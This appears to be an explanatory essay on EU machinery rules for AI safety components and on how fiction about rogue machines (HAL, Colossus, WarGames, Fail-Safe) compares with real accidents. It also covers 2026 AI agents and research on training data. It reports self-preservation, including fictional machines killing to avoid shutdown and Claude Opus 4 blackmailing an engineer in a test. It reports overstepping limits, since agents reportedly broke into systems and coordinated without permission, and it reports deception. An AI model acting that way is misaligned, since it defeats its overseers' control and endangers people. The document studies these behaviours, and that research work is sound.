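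The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, lists six categories that need an outside assessor. These include safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machines that contain them.

Machinery with AI safety functions was also due to fall under the detailed requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed this. The aim was to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. The European Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules by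 2 August 2028.

If the Commission takes all the time it is allowed, the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without those requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises this gap because the regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's obligations, such as those on data governance and quality management.

The gap is real but smaller than it sounds. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so machinery makers would have had longer to comply anyway. EUROGIP adds that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in full, and that manufacturers may rely in the meantime on suitable standards adopted under the AI Act. How much protection workers eventually gain depends on the rules the Commission writes.

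The Omnibus also clarifies that an AI system that only improves performance, convenience or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts a power press to save electricity would normally not count, but it would if a wrong setting could bring the slide down on someone's hand.

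## How stories of machines seizing control compare with the record

Reviews of real accidents trace many of them to errors in specification, design or later changes. In fiction, the cause is usually a machine with a purpose of its own. This is true of five of six well-known stories from 1962 to 1984 in which automated systems get past their safeguards. In the sixth, *Fail-Safe*, an electronic fault starts the disaster.

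### Two ships' computers that defend themselves

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. HAL predicts that a part of the antenna will fail. The astronauts David Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with the part, and an identical computer on Earth disagrees with HAL. The two men shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and agree to disconnect HAL if its prediction proves wrong, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

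HAL then attacks the people who could switch it off:

1. While Poole is working outside the ship, HAL uses a pod to cut off his air.
2. Bowman leaves in another pod to recover him. HAL turns off the life support of three crew members in hibernation. The monitors flash warnings, but nobody on board is awake to read them.
3. HAL refuses to open the doors for Bowman. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," it tells him, in dialogue that Northern Public Radio reproduces.

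Bowman saves himself by getting in through a hand-operated emergency airlock that HAL cannot control, and pulls out HAL's memory modules. In Clarke's novel of the same year, according to the magazine Reactor, HAL attacks by opening the airlocks to let the air out of the ship.

"The Ultimate Computer", a *Star Trek* episode from March 1968, puts a computer called the M-5 in charge of the starship Enterprise for a trial. After it destroys an unmanned freighter, the captain orders it off, but the M-5 has surrounded itself with a force field. It draws power directly from the ship's engines, and the surge kills a crewman who tries to disconnect it. Engineers then cut the circuit it seems to be steering through, but the M-5 has already moved its control elsewhere and left a regular pulse in the old circuit as a decoy. It attacks four ships during what should have been a harmless exercise. The captain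 persuades it that it has committed murder and deserves to die, and it shuts itself down.

### Arsenals without people

The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a novel by D. F. Jones, begins with the United States giving a computer inside a mountain control of its nuclear missiles. The builders give Colossus its own power supply and a barrier of lethal radiation so that no enemy can tamper with it, but the barrier also keeps the builders out.

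Colossus finds a similar Soviet computer and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Programmers try to overload Colossus with data, and it orders their execution. Technicians secretly replace the missiles' firing parts with dummies during maintenance, but Colossus notices and detonates missiles in their silos.

*WarGames* (1983) opens with a drill that the missile crews believe is real, and 22% of the commanders fail to turn their launch keys. Their superiors replace the crews with a computer. A teenager looking for video games dials into it through a back door that its designer left, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer displays a simulated Soviet attack on the command centre's screens, and the officers there nearly retaliate. When they hold back, the computer locks them out and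 starts working out the launch code.

Nobody cuts the power, because if the computer went silent, the silos would treat it as destroyed and launch anyway. The teenager and the designer stop the computer by making it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains briefly that people connected the war computer Skynet to everything and trusted it to run their defences, and that it decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The film mentions no safeguard. The familiar story, in which the operators panic and try to shut Skynet down, comes from the 1991 sequel.

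### The bombers that nobody could recall

*Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, describes its safeguard in the most detail. American bombers fly to a set point and turn back unless they receive a coded order to attack. Silence therefore leads to the safe state, much as a power cut applies the brake on a press. The arrangement fails in four steps:

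1. An unidentified aircraft sends the bombers to their set points. It turns out to be harmless.
2. An electronic fault at headquarters sends the attack code to one group of bombers.
3. Soviet jamming prevents the crews from checking the order by radio.
4. The bombers pass the set point. From then on the crews must ignore spoken orders, because an enemy could imitate a voice. When the jamming stops, even the president cannot call them back.

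The bombers that the two sides fail to shoot down destroy Moscow. To prove that the attack was an accident and prevent a wider war, the president has New York bombed. The designers had protected the crews against a false recall but not against a false order to attack. The film closes with the US government's assurance that its safeguards make such events impossible.

### The stories and the accidents side by side

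| Case | Motive | Knows of the safeguard? | Resists being switched off? | Duration | Can people intervene? | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | Finish the mission; avoid disconnection | Yes | Yes, by killing | Hours | Yes, by hand | Conflicting orders (in Clarke's novels) |
| *Colossus* | End war by ruling | Yes | Yes, with missiles | No end | No | Builders shut people out |
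| "The Ultimate Computer" | Protect itself | Yes | Yes, with a force field and a decoy | Hours | Only by argument | Inventor copied his own mind into it |
| *WarGames* | Win a game | Yes | Locks staff out | Days | Yes, by teaching it | Crews removed; back door left open |
| *The Terminator* | Destroy a perceived threat | Not shown | Only in the sequel | Decades | Only by war | People gave it the arsenal |
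| *Fail-Safe* | None | No | No | Hours | Partly | Electronic fault, jamming, rule on spoken orders |
| Therac-25, Tyler 1986 | None | No | No | 0.3 seconds for the first burst | Not in time | Hardware interlocks removed; programming fault |
| Warsaw 1993 | None | No | No | 9 seconds | No | Fast landing; landing logic |
| Nagoya 1994 | None | No | No | 100 seconds | Yes | Crew errors; autopilot design |
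| Cambrian Coast 2017 | None | No | No | About 11 hours | Yes, but nobody knew | Specification error |
| Petro Rabigh 2017 | The intruders' | The intruders did | No | About ten weeks | Yes, with a key | Attackers; open firewall and key switches |
| Tempe 2018 | None | No | No | 5.6 seconds | Yes, if attentive | Distracted operator; design; weak oversight |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | None | No | No, but it reactivated | About 6 minutes | Yes, if quick | One sensor; assumptions about pilots |
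| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Pass a test | Yes | None described | Two days | Yes, once staff noticed | Test design, access, missing monitor, perhaps training |

Before the AI agents, no machine in the real cases had a motive or knew that a safeguard existed. At Petro Rabigh, people had both the motive and the knowledge. A film also has to give its characters time to understand the danger and argue with the machine, whereas the real events tended to end within seconds or minutes, or to go on unnoticed for hours or weeks.

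### How the stories mislead

People who have learned about dangerous automation from films will watch for a machine that behaves strangely, such as by refusing an order or concealing a plan. Neither happened in Wales, where the signallers saw a normal screen, or at Nagoya, where the autopilot was operating as its mode required.

Stories with a machine as the villain also mislead about the remedy. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Bowman ends the danger by pulling out HAL's modules. In the documented cases, fixing the part that seemed to have failed often left the cause in place. AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25, improved a switch after the Hamilton overdose, but the machine went on injuring patients. Japanese investigators listed twelve causes for the Nagoya crash, more than a film could easily show.

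Storytelling favours this distortion. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by Britain's national academy of sciences and a Cambridge research centre, explains that audiences find stories with conflict more engaging, and that film and television need bodies and human drama. A program that stops and sends no speed restrictions provides neither conflict nor human drama. The report adds that studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why they have kept making Terminator films since 1984.

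### What the stories get right

Several of the stories begin with a human decision to remove a safeguard. In *WarGames*, officers remove the missile crews from the launch process before the computer has done anything wrong, because the crews sometimes refuse a launch order. The officers count a refusal as a failure, but it would protect against a false order. The protection would be weak, since 78% of the commanders would still have launched. Boeing's designers likewise bypassed a working protection, the column cutout, on the 737 MAX.

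The builders of Colossus create a new problem when they protect the machine against sabotage. Designers in Hong Kong also solved one problem but created another when they withheld data from a standby signalling computer.

The M-5's decoy also has a real counterpart in the frozen display in Wales. The display misled people by accident, whereas the fictional computer deceives its engineers on purpose, but in both cases the people at the controls were checking something that no longer reflected the state of the system. The silos in *WarGames* launch if the computer goes silent, so the system has no safe state to fall back to. Aircraft in flight have a milder form of this problem.

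*Fail-Safe* comes closest to an accident report. A component fails, communication is lost, and a sensible rule blocks the remedy in circumstances its designers had not considered, as the landing logic did in Warsaw. The novel depicted a computer accident without a villain more than twenty years before the first Therac-25 overdose.

### HAL's orders and HAL's guilt

The film *2001* never fully explains HAL's behaviour. Clarke's novel describes a conflict in HAL between telling the truth and concealing it. His sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982) explains that officials had ordered HAL to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, although its makers had designed it to process information without distortion or concealment.

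On that account, HAL's failure began with a specification error, because the people who instructed it gave it two requirements it could not meet together. Its twin on Earth diagnosed the antenna correctly, presumably because it had no crew to deceive, so the story is consistent on this point.

HAL's next actions no longer resemble the documented failures. In Tempe, Uber's software repeated the same kind of wrong prediction until the car hit Elaine Herzberg. HAL reasons that it would not have to lie to a dead crew, then acts against each astronaut in turn. Its conflicting orders explain why it wants to escape them, but choosing murder also requires planning and a further gap in its instructions, which apparently did not put the crew's lives first.

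In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a 1997 essay republished by MIT Press, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) asks whether a machine like HAL could be guilty. He starts from the legal requirement of *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which can consist of a purpose or a belief and does not require emotion. Dennett grants a thin kind of belief and desire even to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, because this is the best way to explain and predict its moves. For moral responsibility, he also requires a machine to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. HAL appears to meet this condition, since it comments on its own suspicions and on how hard it finds them to dismiss.

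Dennett then looks for excuses that a court would accept from a person:

- **Insanity.** The strain of the mission may have unbalanced HAL, if it has something like emotions.
- **Brainwashing.** Training reduces responsibility if it leaves someone unable to respond to reasons and new evidence.
- **Duress.** HAL expected disconnection to plunge it into an unimaginable unconsciousness, which might justify self-defence.

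Dennett says that if he had to defend HAL, he would call Bowman's decision to disconnect it assault rather than attempted murder, because Bowman only removes the memory modules and someone could put them back. Although this argument treats HAL as a person, he suggests that if HAL did not understand this, part of the blame might fall on the trainers who never told it.

Dennett thinks the weakest point in HAL's story is the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. HAL's name refers to heuristic programming, which takes shortcuts that may go wrong, so HAL's makers could claim extreme reliability but not perfection. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had been given similar assurances.

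No system in the pre-2025 accidents comes close to Dennett's standard. MCAS had no beliefs about its own beliefs, and few people would say it had beliefs at all. AI agents are harder to classify because they write about their own situation and sometimes about whether they should continue. This text may guide what an agent does next, but it does not prove that the agent holds beliefs in Dennett's fuller sense.

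### How far the AI agents resemble HAL

Like HAL and unlike the Therac-25, the agents that broke into Hugging Face knew about a limit and went past it. Agents at both OpenAI and AISI also acted deceptively, and OpenAI's agents found one another without permission, as Colossus and its Soviet counterpart did.

The conflicting orders in the stories resemble the impossible tasks that many of OpenAI's agents received. But AISI's agents also exceeded their permitted limits on tasks they could have solved within them, so impossible instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

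These incidents differ from HAL's story in three ways. The accounts describe no agent that resisted being switched off. The agents' goal was only to pass a test, and the published evidence shows no plan to govern or destroy anyone. They also did not all act together, since a few refused to join the attack.

*WarGames* is closer to the record than *2001*. Its computer pursues a game's goal with real weapons, and when the teenager asks whether this is a game or real, it asks what the difference is. Anthropic's Mythos 5 similarly mistook the real internet for a simulation, though Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real. The scale differs, since the agents had access to computers and data, not missiles.

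These differences limit what can be said about the agents of 2026 and do not establish how later ones will behave. An agent that gets past a network barrier while pursuing a harmless goal shows that barriers matter even when the goal is not sinister, which is the part of the HAL story that has held up best.

### What the stories do to public debate

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes about intelligent machines, each with a matching fear:

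| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil desires | Alienation: people no longer needing each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their makers |

In their analysis, a hope turns into the fear paired with it when people lose control. The war computers fit the last pair closely, because governments build Colossus and Skynet to gain power over an enemy and then lose control of them. *Fail-Safe* fits less well, because its bombers follow an order that nobody meant to send rather than turning on anyone.

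The Royal Society report found the same concern with control in an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles. It also found that British news media favoured pictures of the Terminator for stories about AI safety. In Japan, the typical intelligent machine was Doraemon, a friendly robot cat.

The report warns that false fears can lead governments to over-regulate, or to spend time regulating dangers that never arrive, while neglecting problems that make duller stories, such as the robustness of digital infrastructure. The Cambrian Coast failure, which happened the year before the report, is a good example of such a problem.

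These effects are plausible, but the report offers little measurement of them. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 specialists and is presented as a record of their discussions, not a systematic review. It calls for a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers, which suggests that the evidence was still limited. Dennett describes a 1981 accident at a factory in Akashi, Japan, where a robotic arm crushed a repairman who had not followed the instructions for shutting it down. A Philadelphia newspaper reported the death. He observes that machines kill workers every day, but this one was a robot, and readers could imagine that it had evil intentions.

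Some of the report's judgements are also out of date. It described the subjects of many AI stories as either a tiny part of current research or decades, perhaps centuries, away. Eight years later, AI agents were deceiving strangers and coordinating a break-in. Humanoid robots that rebel are still fiction, but a warning in 2018 that software might knowingly exceed its limits would not have been unfounded.

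### Whether the stories shape AI models

Language models learn from large collections of text, which include stories about HAL and the Terminator. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019), a researcher suggested that more varied stories could become part of the data used to train real AI systems. In 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in an invented scenario where the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model threatened to reveal the affair in most versions of the test, and called the test "highly contrived" because it left only two real options, blackmail or going offline.

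This result is the closest any AI system in the record has come to HAL's resistance to disconnection. But it came from a story written for the test, with a threatened machine and a guilty secret. The model might have continued the plot because it had learned how such stories usually go.

Anthropic came to a similar view. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that such behaviour came largely from the original training text and that later training had failed to remove it. Its researchers had also considered whether the later training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Safety training at the time used ordinary chat conversations, and in an experiment with a smaller model this kind of training reduced the misbehaviour only slightly. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), names science fiction as the most likely source, as quoted in Ars Technica's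 *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

The Next Web (2026) called this, on one reading, the simplest possible explanation. Anthropic's main supporting result comes from training that reduced the blackmail. The company trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the new material was unrelated to the test scenario. This shows that training text can change how a model behaves, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail. It also does not separate the effect of the stories from that of the principles.

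A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. They then gave each version 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want, such as secretly building a successor loyal to itself. For two of the versions, they added artificial documents about AI systems in similar situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. They excluded one group of scenarios when creating these documents, to test whether any effect would carry over to it.

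| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios used for the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text may partly reflect guessing rather than misalignment. The same goes for the rise to 51%, which did not carry over to the held-back scenarios. The drop after removing text about AI is harder to explain by guessing, because a model with less information about the subject should guess more, yet it chose the misaligned action less often.

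The experiment still does not show how much of this is due to fiction. The filter removed text about hostile machines such as HAL, but also general discussion of AI, including news and research on AI safety. It flagged 9.3% of the main training text. The added documents mixed science fiction passages and film plots with research papers, news articles and lectures. An experiment that removed only the fiction would be more informative. The models were also far weaker than commercial ones, each version was trained only once because of the cost, and choosing between two written answers is very different from breaking into a server.

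The results suggest that developers have more to gain from adding stories about well-behaved AI than from deleting the one in which the computer refuses to open the doors. After the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. The version that had read extra accounts of misbehaving AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that models may need to have encountered bad behaviour before training can teach them to avoid it.
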